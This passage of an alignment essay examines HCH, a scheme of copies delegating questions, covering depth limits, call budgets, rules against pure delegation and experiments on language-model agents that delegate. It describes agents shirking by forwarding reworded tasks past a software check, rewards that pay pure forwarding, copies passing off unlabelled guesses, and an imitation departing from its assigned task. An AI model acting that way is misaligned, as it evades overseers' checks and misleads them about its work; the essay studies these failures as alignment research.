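Three million years of work is certainly enough labour, since it would keep 12,000 people busy for the 250 years or so that it took to get from calculus to general relativity. But nobody in the tree ever has more than a day's education beyond what the person knew at the start. Einstein worked on general relativity for about eight years and could build on what he had learned the year before. A copy that needs calculus has to learn it within its day, or use results it doesn't understand.

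Christiano's guess was conditional on the copies being able to use pointers. Ought describes a pointer as a label that stands for a piece of text, which a copy can open or pass on unopened. Someone summarising a book might open it a few sentences at a time and hand the label for the rest to others. Pointers let a copy work with far more material than it could read in a day, and they would let it write "apply the method in #7" without reading #7. This works well for multiplication, but it is much less clear whether people could discover new physics this way. Describing their days, as Slepnev requested, seems the right way to find out.

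### What reaches the bottom

A depth limit ends the chain without making anyone do more of the work. If the person delegates purely on a question Q, then

Jₙ(Q) = Jₙ₋₁(Q) = … = J₀(Q),

so the top copy receives whatever the lowest copy thought of by itself. In Slepnev's tree, only ten of the billion people would ever see the question, and nine of them would do nothing but relay it.

Endless deferral may produce a worse answer than the top copy would have given without the machine. In the chain of ever more general questions about future people, the copy at level 0 has to answer a question nine steps removed from the original, and every answer above it depends on its guess.

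With cycles, the result depends on how strongly each answer affects the next. The contrary person says the opposite of whatever the machine says. If they would say yes when left alone, they say yes at every even level and no at every odd one. Rafael Harth, another commenter on Christiano's post, defined a trainable version of HCH as the limit that the levels approach as n grows, but this person's answers have no limit. The estimates for the canteen and the cleaning department do converge. If the copy at level 0 guesses that a department costs nothing, the estimate at level 9 is £19,961, close to the correct £20,000. Adding levels helps when each one shrinks the effect of the guess at level 0, and makes no difference when each one passes the guess up unchanged.

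### Does the last copy know it is the last?

Kennaway's question has a partial answer in the depth-limited tree. The copy at level 0 has no machine, so it will find out its level as soon as it tries to use one. The copies above it can't work out their level unless somebody tells them.

Vaniver suggested that Hugh could pass along a number showing how far the question has been subdivided. A copy would then know how many levels are above it, but it also needs to know how many are below. Ought's simplest scheme for getting more than fifteen minutes of work provides this second number. People work on the same problem one after another, and each sees the problem, the previous person's partial answer and the number of calls remaining. With three calls, the first person sees a 2, the second a 1 and the third a 0, so the third knows that their answer is final.

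A copy needs to know its level mainly to judge how much it can ask for. In Slepnev's tree, a question from the top copy gets 111,111,111 days of work, or about 300,000 years. A question from level 5 gets about 30 years, and one from level 1 gets a single day. "What would physics be like if everyone measured the same speed of light?" is a sensible question near the top, but at level 1 it would get one person's hasty essay. "Differentiate this formula" is fine at level 1 but a waste near the top.

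Game theorists have studied a simple case of the same trouble, in a puzzle that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A man is driving home at night. The first exit leads to a frightening road and the second leads home. If he passes both, he ends up at a motel. The exits look alike, and he is too absent-minded to remember at the second whether he has passed the first, so he needs one rule for both. If he always turns off, he gets the frightening road, and if he always drives on, he gets the motel.

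He can do better by choosing at random. Say the frightening road is worth 0 to him, home 4 and the motel 1. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, he can expect

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is largest at p = 2/3, where it comes to 4/3. With a sign at the exits, he could have had 4.

Piccione and Rubinstein thought the example paradoxical because the driver's reasoning at an exit seems to conflict with the plan he made before setting out. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the two stages differ but that there is no inconsistency. The plan matters more for HCH, since the person can choose a policy before anyone builds the tree. A copy is in the driver's position if it should ask for help at one level and answer at the next but sees the same thing at both. Randomising would help it somewhat if the copies' coin flips were independent,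 but telling each copy its level would help much more.

Knowing the level also weakens one excuse for forwarding, which is that a copy further down will do the work. A copy at level 1 knows that the copy below is the same person with no machine, so it can't tell itself that the reply will be anyone's considered judgment. A copy at level 9 can still use the excuse, because someone in the nine levels below might do the work.

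### Handing out a budget

A depth limit gives every copy the same allowance, whether or not its question needs it. A budget limits the total amount of work and lets the copies decide where that work goes. Ought writes f(x, n) for a method that works on a task x with at most n calls to a human worker, and treats HCH as the case where n has no limit. Ought would like a guarantee that, for any quality of answer the system can achieve, some finite amount of work is enough.

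Each node has a budget of calls. When it asks a subquestion, it sets the maximum number of calls that the copies below it may use. The reply includes the number they used, and the node subtracts only that number from its budget. Ought took this arrangement from an earlier program by Christiano.

A delegation tree with a finite call budget must end. Suppose each copy uses one call to work on one question. A copy with a budget of B calls uses one itself and can pass on at most B − 1, so the budget falls by at least one at every step down the tree. Since a copy needs at least one call to work, no path starting from that copy can contain more than B copies.

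The whole tree can't contain more than B copies either. When B = 1, the node is the only copy, because it has no calls left to ask a question. Suppose the limit holds for every budget smaller than B. A node with a budget of B gives each subquestion fewer than B calls, so the number of copies that work on a subquestion is at most the number of calls it received. The node can reassign only unused calls, so its subquestions together use at most B − 1. Adding the node itself gives at most B copies, so the tree ends if each copy finishes its own fifteen minutes.

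Without a minimum charge, each copy could pass on half of its budget and charge itself the rest. The budget could then shrink from 100 to 50 to 25 and so on without ever running out.

The proof does not depend on what the questions say, so it covers forwarding, deferral, cycles and endless rewording, and nobody has to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. This is a considerable advantage over keeping a list of earlier questions, which someone can get around by rewording a question.

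### A hundred calls, spent two ways

Suppose the top copy has 100 calls and the person forwards every question unchanged. The top copy uses one call and passes on 99, the second passes on 98, and so on. The hundredth copy has only one call, so it can't delegate and has to answer alone. The other 99 copies just pass its answer back up, so the process uses 100 calls to get an answer that one person could have given with one.

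Now suppose each copy splits its question into three parts for as long as it can afford to, and shares its calls equally among them:

| Copies | Calls each one holds | What each one passes on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 33 calls to each of three copies |
| 3 | 33 | 10 calls to each of three copies, with 2 left over |
| 9 | 10 | 3 calls to each of three copies |
| 27 | 3 | 1 call to each of two copies |
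| 54 | 1 | Nothing |

This tree has 94 copies, and no path through it is longer than five copies. Fifty-four answer small questions alone, and the other 40 divide questions and combine replies. The six unused calls return to the top copy, which could use them to have someone check the total.

The top copy can't tell these cases apart by the number of calls, since the chain of idle copies used 100 and the tree used 94. Somebody would have to look at the structure. Ought has proposed a command that turns the whole tree into an object that copies can examine, for instance by asking what the calls were used for. A hundred copies that each asked the question they had received would be easy to spot. This may not be as easy in larger trees, because each copy can look at only a small part, and Ought thinks that reasoning about a large computation in this way may be as hard as the original problem.

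Returning unused calls helps because people rarely know in advance which part of a problem is hard. Suppose the top copy has 99 calls to divide among three subquestions and allows 33 for the first. If answering it takes only one call, the top copy has 98 left and can give 49 to each of the other two.

Forwarding a task also uses up part of the budget, though only a small part in a large tree. Each pointless relay wastes one per cent of a budget of 100 calls, while a thousand relays in a row waste about a millionth of Slepnev's billion calls.

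### Budgets and stored answers

Ought hoped that shrinking budgets would replace Patchwork's loop check, but saw that they would make it harder for the program to reuse people's earlier actions. If the context shows the budget, the program treats "What is 3 × 19?" with 40 calls left as different from the same question with 41 calls left, so someone has to answer it again.

Ought lists three possible remedies. The program could round the budget to the nearest power of ten, as Christiano did in some of his programs. It could put the budget behind a pointer, so that a copy sees it only if it asks. Or it could replace exact matching with a predictor that treats similar contexts alike.

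Rounding brings back some of the earlier trouble. If copies keep passing a question down unchanged, starting from one with 100 calls, the next 44 also see "100", because 56 is still closer to 100 than to 10. The next 50 see "10", and the last five see "1". The real budget keeps falling, so the chain still ends, but a copy that sees "1" can't tell whether it is the last or the fifth from last. It may plan to ask one more question and find that its remaining budget is too small.

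A pointer to the budget seems the better solution for easy questions. A copy asked for 3 × 19 has no reason to look up its budget, so its context is the same whatever the budget is, and Patchwork can reuse the answer. A copy with a hard question would look it up, and the person may well want to respond differently with 10 calls than with 1,000.

### What people did with their budgets

Ought also tried budgets with real people, in a web app called Mosaic. After testing the app informally with one user at a time, Ought ran seven one-hour online experiments, according to its *Progress update* (2018). Each had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one experiment, they worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Each question had a time budget, which participants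 used up as they worked and could pass on to subquestions. Participants generally had 90 seconds for each piece of work.

The 90-second limit did force people to divide the questions, but it also led to frantic activity that may have made the task needlessly hard. Ought became more hopeful about giving people more time and instead limiting how much they could read and write, for example to 400 characters each way. This seems right for HCH too, because a copy in a hurry has a good reason to pass its question on, and a length limit still leaves it time to think about what to write.

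Participants also disagreed about whether to use up a budget or return the part they couldn't use well. They proposed norms but didn't consistently follow any of them. Either habit can hide idleness, because someone who returns 99 of 100 calls may have had an easy question or may not have tried, and someone who uses all 100 may have been thorough or may have forwarded everything.

Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when the work was divided, and participants finished only a few of those they attempted. Ought therefore introduced "oracles", participants with unlimited budgets and full background information, to answer the subquestions that would reveal least about whether the method works. Ought thought its participants could learn to solve the SAT questions reliably with more practice and more time, and described the method as neither surprisingly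 easy nor surprisingly hard. The experiments were exploratory, and the participants were different people, not copies.

In a companion project called Relay, people took turns working on programming puzzles. Each had ten minutes and left notes for the next. They made 281 attempts on 40 problems and solved four. The low success rate is hard to interpret because some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone, and some made errors that they passed on to strangers. But Ought noticed that people needed several attempts before they learned to make things easier for the next person rather than try to get as far as possible themselves. If someone who hadn't learned this delegated to copies of themselves, the copies would all make the same mistake.

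### When the calls run out

A copy that doesn't have enough budget left to get the help it needs still has to return something. Ought gives an example from Patchwork, where a copy can put the reply to one question into another without opening it. It might ask for 3 × 17 and then ask for seven times the result. If the first question fails, the next copy receives "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?"

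The program therefore needs a way to mark an answer as failed. Ought suggests that each subquestion could have two continuations, one for success and one for failure. The program would follow the more likely one and go back if it turned out to be wrong, much as a processor predicts which instructions it will need next.

The copies above also need a sensible way of responding to failure. Suppose each of the 54 copies at the bottom of the three-way tree has a 2% chance of failing. If every copy gives up when any of its subquestions fails, the top copy gets an answer with probability

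0.98⁵⁴ ≈ 0.34.

Vaniver's mathematicians are less fragile. A copy that asks for three lemmas gets, for each one, a proof, a disproof or a report that nobody could decide it. The copy can then look for a different route or ask again. Ought regards asking again with a larger budget as an important special case.

Asking again needn't be very wasteful. Suppose a copy allows a subquestion 10 calls and doubles the allowance after each failed attempt. If the question needs 70 calls, the attempts use at most 10 + 20 + 40 + 80 = 150. Because the allowance doubles, the failed attempts together always use fewer calls than the final attempt's allowance. In Ought's version where no answer is final, a larger budget would let work on the same question continue, which would avoid most of the repetition.

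A copy that runs out of calls should say so, even if it also gives its best guess. If a question passes unchanged through a hundred calls and the last copy says that it can't answer, the top copy at least learns that the calls achieved nothing. Guessing without saying so is more dangerous, because the top copy then gets a guess that looks like the product of a hundred people's work.

### Hurrying the person up

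Steiner's version of HCH has neither a fixed depth nor a visible budget. He assumes the tree will end by itself, but adds that if this is in doubt, one can imagine a safeguard that eventually hurries the person into a decision. Copies near the top could then work without thinking about levels or calls, and only those far down would see a message to answer now.

The message would break a chain of forwarding, because the copy that receives it sees something the copies above didn't. But it would have to appear after only a few levels, or be triggered by the total number of copies instead of by depth. If each copy asks two questions and the message appears at the thousandth level, more than 10³⁰⁰ copies will have started work by then.

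The person may also know about the message. If the copies' shared policy is to decide only when told to, every hard question will go down to the level where the message appears. A copy there will answer in a hurry, probably after the question has turned into one about method, far removed from the original. The safeguard guarantees an answer, but it leaves the final decision to the copies with the least time to make it.

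### What a limit costs

Limits might also prevent a tree from solving problems that an unlimited one could solve. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) work out when this happens. They consider a language model that can call a fresh copy of itself on a subtask and gets back only the answer, which is essentially plain HCH with a model in the person's place. Each copy's context, the text it can have in front of it, is limited, but the running time is not.

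A model that never calls a copy has to stop when its context fills up, unless it regularly replaces its notes with a summary and continues from there. By summarizing this way, a model with a context of size S can solve any problem that a computer with a memory of about size S can solve. Yang and colleagues prove that no other way of managing a single context lets a model solve more problems.

They also prove that recursion to a fixed depth achieves no more than this, however many questions each copy asks. This is because the copies can work one at a time. Only one path through the tree is then in use at any moment, so ten levels require at most ten sets of notes. One desk with room for ten sets would be enough for Slepnev's entire tree. A billion people could take turns at it for a day each, throwing away each set of notes when they had finished with it, and after three million years they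 would reach the same answer that HCH gives at once.

If the depth can instead grow with the problem, the notes of all the waiting copies add up to a memory far larger than any one copy's context. With a context of size S, such a tree can solve any problem that a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in S, even if the computer needs an exponentially large memory. One example is deciding who wins from a position in Go when the board can be of any size. Complexity theorists widely believe, but haven't proved, that trees of fixed depth and moderate context can't solve all such problems. In *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, Hubinger had already proved that HCH itself can solve the same class of problems.

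A tree can still be powerful if its depth is limited. Hubinger's countdown is a depth limit too, since the step number falls at every level and the copy at step 0 asks nobody. This limit doesn't make the tree less powerful, because the top copy chooses a starting number to suit the problem, and even a 30-digit number takes up little space in a question. A limit does harm when it stays the same however hard the question is. The top copy therefore has to estimate how much work its question needs, which is possible for a computer program with a known running time but very hard for a question about ethics.

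The theorems also rest on generous assumptions. Each copy must be able to read the whole original problem, so recursion doesn't help with an input too long for the context. The depth may have to be exponential. Without stored answers, the number of calls in one of the two proofs can grow roughly like 4ᵗ for a computation of t steps, which is about a trillion when t is 20. Storing answers limits this growth because each question is worked out only once. This makes the conflict between visible budgets and stored answers more serious, since the deepest trees need both the most.

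Every copy must also carry out its step without error. If each of 1,000 steps is right 99.9% of the time and any mistake spoils the result, the final answer is right only 37% of the time. Yang and colleagues point out that a single long chain of reasoning has the same weakness, and that recursion at least throws away the faulty working inside a subtask. Even one extra level of recursion can hurt in practice. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) found that two language models did worse on a long-document test with two levels than with one.

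A shallow tree may still have advantages that the theorems don't measure. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares models that see only the current subproblem with models that see the full record of the work so far. A full-record model can do whatever the other can with only slightly more machinery, and given enough data it did about as well on problems like those it was trained on. On longer problems it failed badly because it had learned shortcuts. For example, it might copy an intermediate result that had happened to equal the final answer throughout training, a shortcut that a model seeing only the current subproblem can't learn.

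For hard judgments, the most important assumption in the proofs is that somebody already has a program that solves the problem. The proofs show how copies can carry out that program one step at a time. Nobody has such a program for deciding how much future people should count, so a deeper tree lets the copies do more work but doesn't give them a method.

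## Rules against pure delegation

Depth limits and budgets restrict how much copies can delegate, but they don't specify what a copy should do with its own fifteen minutes. A rule for the person can specify this, and it would apply at every node of the delegation tree.

Three of the rules below come from the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*. The other two adapt techniques that Christiano describes in *Implementing our considered judgment*, though he doesn't present them as rules.

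| Rule | What each copy does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Answer what you can | Answers any question it can, splits a question only if it is too complicated, and combines the replies | Vaniver |
| Ask only smaller questions | Consults others only about questions smaller than its own, in an order where no chain of ever smaller questions goes on forever | Kennaway |
| Do some of the work first | Hands a question on only after adding something the next copy can use | Adapted from Christiano |
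| Admit defeat | Reports that it couldn't make progress instead of handing the question on | Vaniver |
| Keep the verdict | Asks for facts, arguments and methods, but never for the answer itself | Adapted from Christiano |

### Answer what you can

To Vaniver, a tree of copies who follow this rule looked as if it would terminate. It does, provided that splitting always leads to questions the person can answer. If k rounds of splitting are always enough and no copy asks more than b questions, the tree has at most 1 + b + … + bᵏ copies. Multiplying 351 by 5019 took three rounds, with at most three questions per copy. The formula gives a maximum of 40 copies for those values, and the multiplication needed seven.

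The rule forbids pure delegation by requiring a copy to either answer its question or split it, but it doesn't prevent cycles. The copies who kept asking about malaria vaccines and malaria drugs could say they were splitting a complicated question into parts.

The difficulty with the question about future people is the word "can". Anyone can write down an opinion, so on a loose reading the top copy answers at once and never uses the machine. On a stricter reading, a copy answers only if it feels sure enough. Suppose the person wants to be 80% sure, but feels only 60% sure about future people, about how to approach the question, and about how to choose an approach. Then no copy ever answers, but if the person lowers the bar to 50%, the top copy answers immediately. No bar makes good use of the machine unless the person feels surer about some of the questions further down.

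The copy also decides for itself what counts as splitting the question. It could ask "How much do the interests of the unborn matter?" and "When does the future begin?" This would pass on the original question in different words, along with a trivial one, and the next copy could do the same.

### Ask only smaller questions

Kennaway suggested that Hugh never turn to the machine as a first resort. Hugh should ask it only about questions smaller than his own "in some well-ordered sense", and do the rest of the work himself.

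This rule guarantees that the tree ends. If a tree went on forever, at least one branch below the top copy would also have to go on forever, because each copy has time for only a limited number of questions. The same reasoning applies to the copy at the head of that branch and to each one after it, which gives an endless path. The questions on that path would get smaller forever, which is impossible in this order. The rule also prevents cycles, since a question in a cycle would have to be smaller than itself. Rewording a question doesn't satisfy the rule unless the new wording is smaller.

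Arithmetic has a suitable measure of size. We can give a multiplication two points for each nonzero digit and one for each zero. Then 351 × 5019 scores 13, 300 × 5019 scores 11, 3 × 5019 scores 9, and the two questions at the bottom score 7 and 6. The final addition would score 28, but we can count every addition as smaller than every multiplication. The order still has no endless descent, because a descending chain can switch from multiplication to addition only once.

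It is difficult to invent a useful measure for hard judgments. Requiring each delegated question to have fewer words than the last would guarantee that delegation ends. But the question about future people could shrink to "What matters?" and then to "Why?", leaving the last copy with a harder question than the top one had.

Measuring a question's size in years works better. A copy asked how much people 500 years from now should count could ask another copy about people 499 years from now, and then decide whether one more year makes a difference. After 500 steps the chain reaches people alive today, who count in full. The number of years is a good measure of size, but it doesn't measure what makes the question hard, because every copy on the way still has to judge for itself whether a year makes a difference. If the person thinks it makes none, the top copy answers 1. If they favour a discount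 of 1% a year, it answers 1/145.

The rule also forbids some useful questions. The path-finding program in Christiano and colleagues' experiments resubmitted its own question and then checked the reply. This method worked well. Most questions about method also have no obvious size, so a person who followed the rule strictly would have to give up much of what Christiano hopes will help with ethics.

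The size of a question also doesn't show whether the copy that asked it did any work. The copy given 300 × 5019 could properly ask for 3 × 5019 and then return 15,057 without adding the zeros. Kennaway's requirement that Hugh do the rest himself rules this out, but checking whether he did means looking at more than the sizes of the questions.

### What the copies add to one person's thinking

Kennaway doubted that his own proposal achieved anything. If every question leads only to smaller ones, Hugh could work through them all himself, one after another. At best, the machine would give him the same answer faster.

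This is fair for one multiplication, but Hugh has a limited life. Someone who works 250 days a year for 40 years works 10,000 days. If each copy works for a day and can ask ten questions, a tree with four levels does 1,111 days of work, and a tree with five does 11,111, which is more than a career. Slepnev's ten-level tree does three million years of work. With trees this large, getting the same answer faster means getting an answer that the unaided person would not have lived to reach.

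This reply assumes that a day's work by a new copy is worth as much as another day from someone who has studied the problem for years. Harth doubts this. He compares a copy who has an hour at the top of a delegation tree with one person who thinks for a hundred years. Both break the problem into parts, but the lone thinker can revise the breakdown millions of times, while the copy can make only the revisions that fit in an hour.

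In Harth's model, people who understand a problem better ask better questions about it, so each reply increases their understanding by a fixed fraction c. After t replies, their understanding has grown by a factor of (1 + c)ᵗ. If each reply adds 10% and the copy has time for 50 replies in its hour, its understanding grows 117-fold. The lone thinker settles only small questions, and each might add a thousandth as much, or 0.01%. At one question a minute, they catch up after about 48,000 questions, or a hundred eight-hour days, and can then keep going.

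A copy could ask others which question to ask next, but Harth thinks this helps only a little, because a good next question usually depends on the answers so far. He concludes that HCH can handle everything up to some level of difficulty, beyond which a node would fail even with perfect answers to all its subquestions.

The numbers are only illustrative, but the model shows that Kennaway's objection depends on how well a problem can be divided among copies. Copies can do far more than one person could in a lifetime if the problem divides well, but they may do worse than one person with enough time if it doesn't. The question about future people seems more like a problem that divides poorly, since philosophers who work on such questions often spend decades revising what they think the question is.

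### Do some of the work first

Christiano's method for carrying out a long computation one step at a time follows this rule. For example, suppose the top copy is asked how many steps it takes to get from 27 to 1, where each step halves the number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one. The top copy works out that the next number is 82 and asks another copy how many steps it takes from there. The reply is 110, so the top copy answers 111. The chain ends after 112 copies, even though the numbers climb as high as 9,232 on the way.

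If every copy must do at least one step of a task that takes N steps, the chain can't contain more than N working copies. This rule doesn't guarantee that the chain ends if the task has no finite number of steps. A computation that never halts would produce an endless chain of copies, even though each did at least one step.

Passing on the rest of a task is not always shirking. *Harness as a Language* (2026) describes a language-model agent that received a question after 69 hand-offs in a row. Each earlier agent had passed on the full history of the work, so this one could search it for what it needed, and it answered correctly. In a system where each agent had to copy out its instructions for the next, the instructions were lost after dozens of hand-offs. A copy in HCH that adds a step but garbles the question could do more harm than one that merely forwards it.

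On the question of future people, each copy might add a paragraph of argument and pass the growing essay on. There is always another argument to add, so the copies could all obey the rule without anyone reaching a decision. They could also obey it by adding trivia, such as the fact that future people will need water. To exclude this, the rule would have to require each addition to leave less for the next copy to do. We would then need to measure how much is left, which is the same problem we had with Kennaway's rule.

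### Admit defeat

Vaniver also suggested that a copy could tell the one above that it didn't know how to make progress. Reporting this instead of delegating again ends that branch of the tree. It is most useful when the copy above has other options, as Vaniver's mathematicians do.

The rule doesn't prevent endless deferral, because the copies who kept asking about methods weren't stuck. Each had thought of a sensible next question. Copies in a cycle are stuck, but they don't know it unless they can see a list of earlier questions.

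Suppose the copy who is asked how to approach the question about future people does report defeat. The top copy then knows it has to decide without an agreed method, which is better than waiting forever. But the top copy is just as scrupulous, so it might report defeat as well. HCH would then return nothing on a question where the person, if pressed, would have given a thoughtful opinion.

Reporting failure is also the easiest way to shirk, since a copy can do it after ten seconds. The copy that delegated the task could ask for a list of everything tried, but the shirking copy could easily list approaches it had barely considered.

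David Udell, who wrote about HCH as a doctoral student in philosophy, proposed a stricter version. He worried that some questions might change a copy's goals, so he wanted the person to follow a rulebook and answer "unable to safely answer this question" to political questions, for instance. One reader asked whether this meant giving up on HCH's help with moral and social progress. Udell thought it did, at least for the first generation of such systems. He would presumably have to give up on the question about future people too.

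### Keep the verdict

A person who asked their copies only for the methods and considerations Christiano has in mind, and never for the answer itself, could not delegate purely. Whatever the copies did, the person at the top would have to read the arguments about future people and make up their own mind.

A rule against pure delegation is needlessly strict for arithmetic. When multiplying 351 by 5019, the top copy asked another copy to add the last three numbers and returned the total unchanged, which did no harm. The rule makes more sense for hard judgments, where weighing the arguments is a large part of the work.

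A rule against pure delegation doesn't make the tree of delegation end. A copy that has to list considerations can ask another which kinds are relevant, and that copy can ask a third how to tell. We could limit the tree to two levels by requiring copies who supply considerations to work alone. The top copy could then consult twenty others, but because they are all the same person, their lists would probably be much the same.

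A copy can also get someone else's verdict without asking for it. It could request the main considerations "with the weight each deserves". If the reply gives 70% to impartiality and 30% to special ties with the living, the copy has hardly anything left to decide. A reply with nine arguments for one side and one for the other has a similar effect. Joe Collman, who works on AI alignment, pointed out to Udell that a short message can convert its reader indirectly, by prompting further questions whose answers persuade the reader.

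### Who enforces the rules

Kennaway writes that Hugh "must resolve" to follow the rule. If he resolves this before the process starts, every copy begins with the same resolution. Occasional lapses would do little harm if they were random, because the copy that received a forwarded question would probably work on it. But people usually have reasons for breaking a resolution. If a copy forwards a question because it is unpleasant, the next copy will find it unpleasant too and may also forward it.

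Developers can also train an AI to delegate well. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) describes a way to train a language model that can call new instances of itself. The model has to learn when to solve a task directly and when to delegate. This is close to Vaniver's rule, except that nobody has to define "too complicated".

Rewards for delegation need care, however. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, reward each act of delegation according to how many of the tree's leaves lie below it:

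reward = R × (leaves below this delegation) / (leaves in the whole tree),

where R is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the tree did on the original task. They say that trivial hand-offs earn almost nothing. That is true when an agent hands over a trivial part of its task. But if it hands its entire task to one other agent, every leaf lies below that delegation, and the reward is the full R. An agent that splits the task among three others, who each do their part alone, gets only R/3 for each delegation. In a chain of 99 agents who forward the task to a hundredth, who completes it, all 99 hand-offs earn the full R.

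Lyu and colleagues give agents a separate reward for completing their own subtasks, but this doesn't necessarily prevent pure delegation, because an agent that forwards its subtask and returns a good answer may well meet all the criteria for success.

A third option is to build the rule into the software. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes a coding agent whose helpers can call further helpers. To prevent pure delegation, a helper that calls another must state which work it is handing over and which it is keeping. If it can't name any work it is keeping, the software rejects the call and tells the helper to do the work itself.

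Ehrlich and Blackman argue that responsibility shrinks at every level, so delegation must end even without a depth limit. This doesn't quite follow. If every helper keeps 1% of its task and passes on the rest, 0.99¹⁰⁰ or about 37% of the original task is left after a hundred levels, and some is left after any number of levels. The argument works only if there is a smallest piece of work that a helper can keep.

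Helpers also write their own descriptions of the work they keep, and "I will check the result" might be enough to pass. The software doesn't apply the check when a helper calls several others in parallel, so a helper could hand over its whole task together with something trivial. Ehrlich and Blackman saw no runaway delegation in their evaluation, but their benchmark tested how well agents gather information from long texts. That work is easy to divide, so the agents had little reason to look for loopholes.

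### Rules and faithful imitation

Enforcing the rules may also undermine the reason for trusting HCH. Collman raised this problem when he discussed Udell's paper, although he was concerned with keeping copies to their task in general, not just with delegation.

An AI trained to approximate HCH is supposed to be trustworthy because it imitates a trustworthy person. Collman imagines that this person knows that answering "42" will save the world and that any other answer will doom it. Someone then asks for the capital of France. A good person would say "42", so a faithful imitation must say it too, and it fails at the task because it shares the person's values.

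Collman admits that the example is contrived and gives a more practical one. Suppose that correctly answering a question would do some good, but answering a second question, which nobody has asked, would do a thousand times as much. The person might reasonably answer the second question. If developers want the AI to answer the first one anyway, they want it to stop imitating the person in such cases. They then need another reason to trust it, and he didn't know of one.

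He didn't think checking the answers would solve the problem. If the software rejected "42", the person would look for some permitted way to convey it. The check would make this harder but would not change what the person wanted.

Udell replied that the aim was to build an AI research assistant that would help people design better systems later. He thought a "meek" hierarchy, which worked on whatever question it received even if a better one was available, was fine for that purpose. He agreed with Collman that developers would probably imitate a group of researchers rather than one person, and thought a group might be more robust. Collman had no objection to a meek hierarchy, but he hadn't seen an argument that imitating people would produce one. He added that the person's reasons for departing from a task could suddenly become much stronger, for instance if the task was to supply the missing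 piece of a far more powerful AI.

Collman seems right that obedience needs a separate justification, but how much this matters for the rules against delegation depends on who enforces them. If the person adopts a rule willingly, there is no conflict, since a faithful imitation of someone who keeps a rule will keep it too. Udell's rulebook relies on this, because the AI learns from a person who is following the book. Collman worries about cases where the reasons to break a rule are stronger than any in the training data. Some models would then keep the rule and others wouldn't, and sometimes breaking it would be right.

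Software that rejects a call doesn't interfere with the imitation either. It changes the machine that the person can consult, and the copy responds to the rejection as the person would, perhaps by making up some work to do itself. Training with rewards does interfere, because it changes the copy's policy. It might make a copy work on a question it would have forwarded, but the answer would no longer be what the person would have said.

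This hardly matters for 3 × 19, since the answer is the same whoever gives it. It matters more for the question about future people. A thoughtful person might decide that the question is badly framed and pass on a better one, and an AI that had learned never to pass questions on would lack that part of the person's judgment.

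## What language-model agents do when they can delegate

An AI agent can start new instances of the language model it runs on, give each one a task and use the results. As in the recursive models that Yang and colleagues study, the instances all have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Since people can't be copied this way, such agents are the closest thing to a working HCH.

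### Chains of agents that do no work

*ReDel* (Zhu, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2024) reports how often agents pass a task on without working on it. The software gives the first agent, called the root, a function that starts another agent with written instructions. The new agent can do the task itself or split it up and delegate again. In the tests, the root had no other tools, so it had to delegate anything that required a search or a database.

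They tested two models that are now old, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, on samples from three benchmarks. FanOutQA contains questions that require facts from many Wikipedia articles, such as how many people the world's five largest banks employ. TravelPlanner contains requests for travel plans that fit a budget. WebArena contains tasks to do on websites, such as finding the best-rated ergonomic chair in a shop.

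Zhu and colleagues read the logs and found two common failures. In undercommitment, an agent delegates the task it was given without doing any work. In overcommitment, an agent takes on too much, typically making so many searches that the results push the original task out of its context. It may then return a summary of whatever text is left.

These failures were counted by the shape of each tree. A tree of one or two agents counted as overcommitted, and a chain of three or more agents, each with at most one child, counted as undercommitted.

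| Benchmark | Runs | GPT-4o, undercommitted | GPT-4o, overcommitted | GPT-3.5-turbo, undercommitted | GPT-3.5-turbo, overcommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FanOutQA | 310 | 11.3% | 22.7% | 1.1% | 40.8% |
| TravelPlanner | 180 | 0.5% | 41.1% | 0% | 96.7% |
| WebArena | 271 | 44.8% | 31.3% | 17.7% | 54.6% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more inclined to delegate, and that this can lead to undercommitment. Results from two models are weak evidence of a trend, and the counting rule is crude. A chain in which every agent did one useful step would count as undercommitted. Because the root had to delegate, a run in which its only child sensibly did a simple task alone would count as overcommitted. An agent that consulted three others and returned the first reply without reading it would count as neither.

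The 44.8% figure is therefore not the share of runs in which agents did nothing. It may be high partly because many website tasks have steps that must happen in order, which suits a chain. But the logs also contain real buck-passing, with some agents on all three benchmarks delegating until they reached the depth limit or ran out of time.

The usual cause was that an agent wrongly decided it lacked the tools for the task and assumed its child would have them. The same reasoning would have been correct for the root, whose children did have tools it lacked. It was wrong for agents further down, but they all ran on the same model, so each could make the same mistake. The tired copy who forwards a question after ten minutes makes a similar error about the next copy.

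ReDel already blocked the simplest form of this. If an agent tries to delegate exactly the instructions it received, the software refuses and tells it to do the task or break it into smaller pieces. Zhu and colleagues report that some undercommitment still occurs. An agent can satisfy the rule by changing a word, so the remaining chains presumably consisted of the same task reworded.

Even with these failures, GPT-4o completed more website tasks when it could delegate (20.3%) than when it worked alone (16.2%), and a judging model accepted more of its FanOutQA answers (49.4% compared with 39.4%). But it was worse at recognising impossible website tasks. Going by the published percentages, it identified 9 of the 14 when it could delegate and 11 when it worked alone. Agents that can delegate a hopeless task may be slower to give up on it, though a difference of two tasks could easily be chance.

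### One level of recursion or two

Wang's reproduction of Recursive Language Models directly compares different recursion depths. In this method, devised by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, a model works in a programming environment that holds a long document. It writes code to search the document, cut it up and call further instances of the model on the pieces, rather than reading it from start to finish. Those instances just answer at depth 1, but at depth 2 they get their own programming environments and can make further calls.

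Wang used two tests. In S-NIAH, the model has to find one phrase hidden in a long irrelevant text. In OOLONG, it has to classify almost every entry in a data set and combine the results. The table gives the scores in per cent.

| Test | Model | No recursion | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH | DeepSeek v3.2 | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| S-NIAH | Kimi K2 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| OOLONG | DeepSeek v3.2 | 0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
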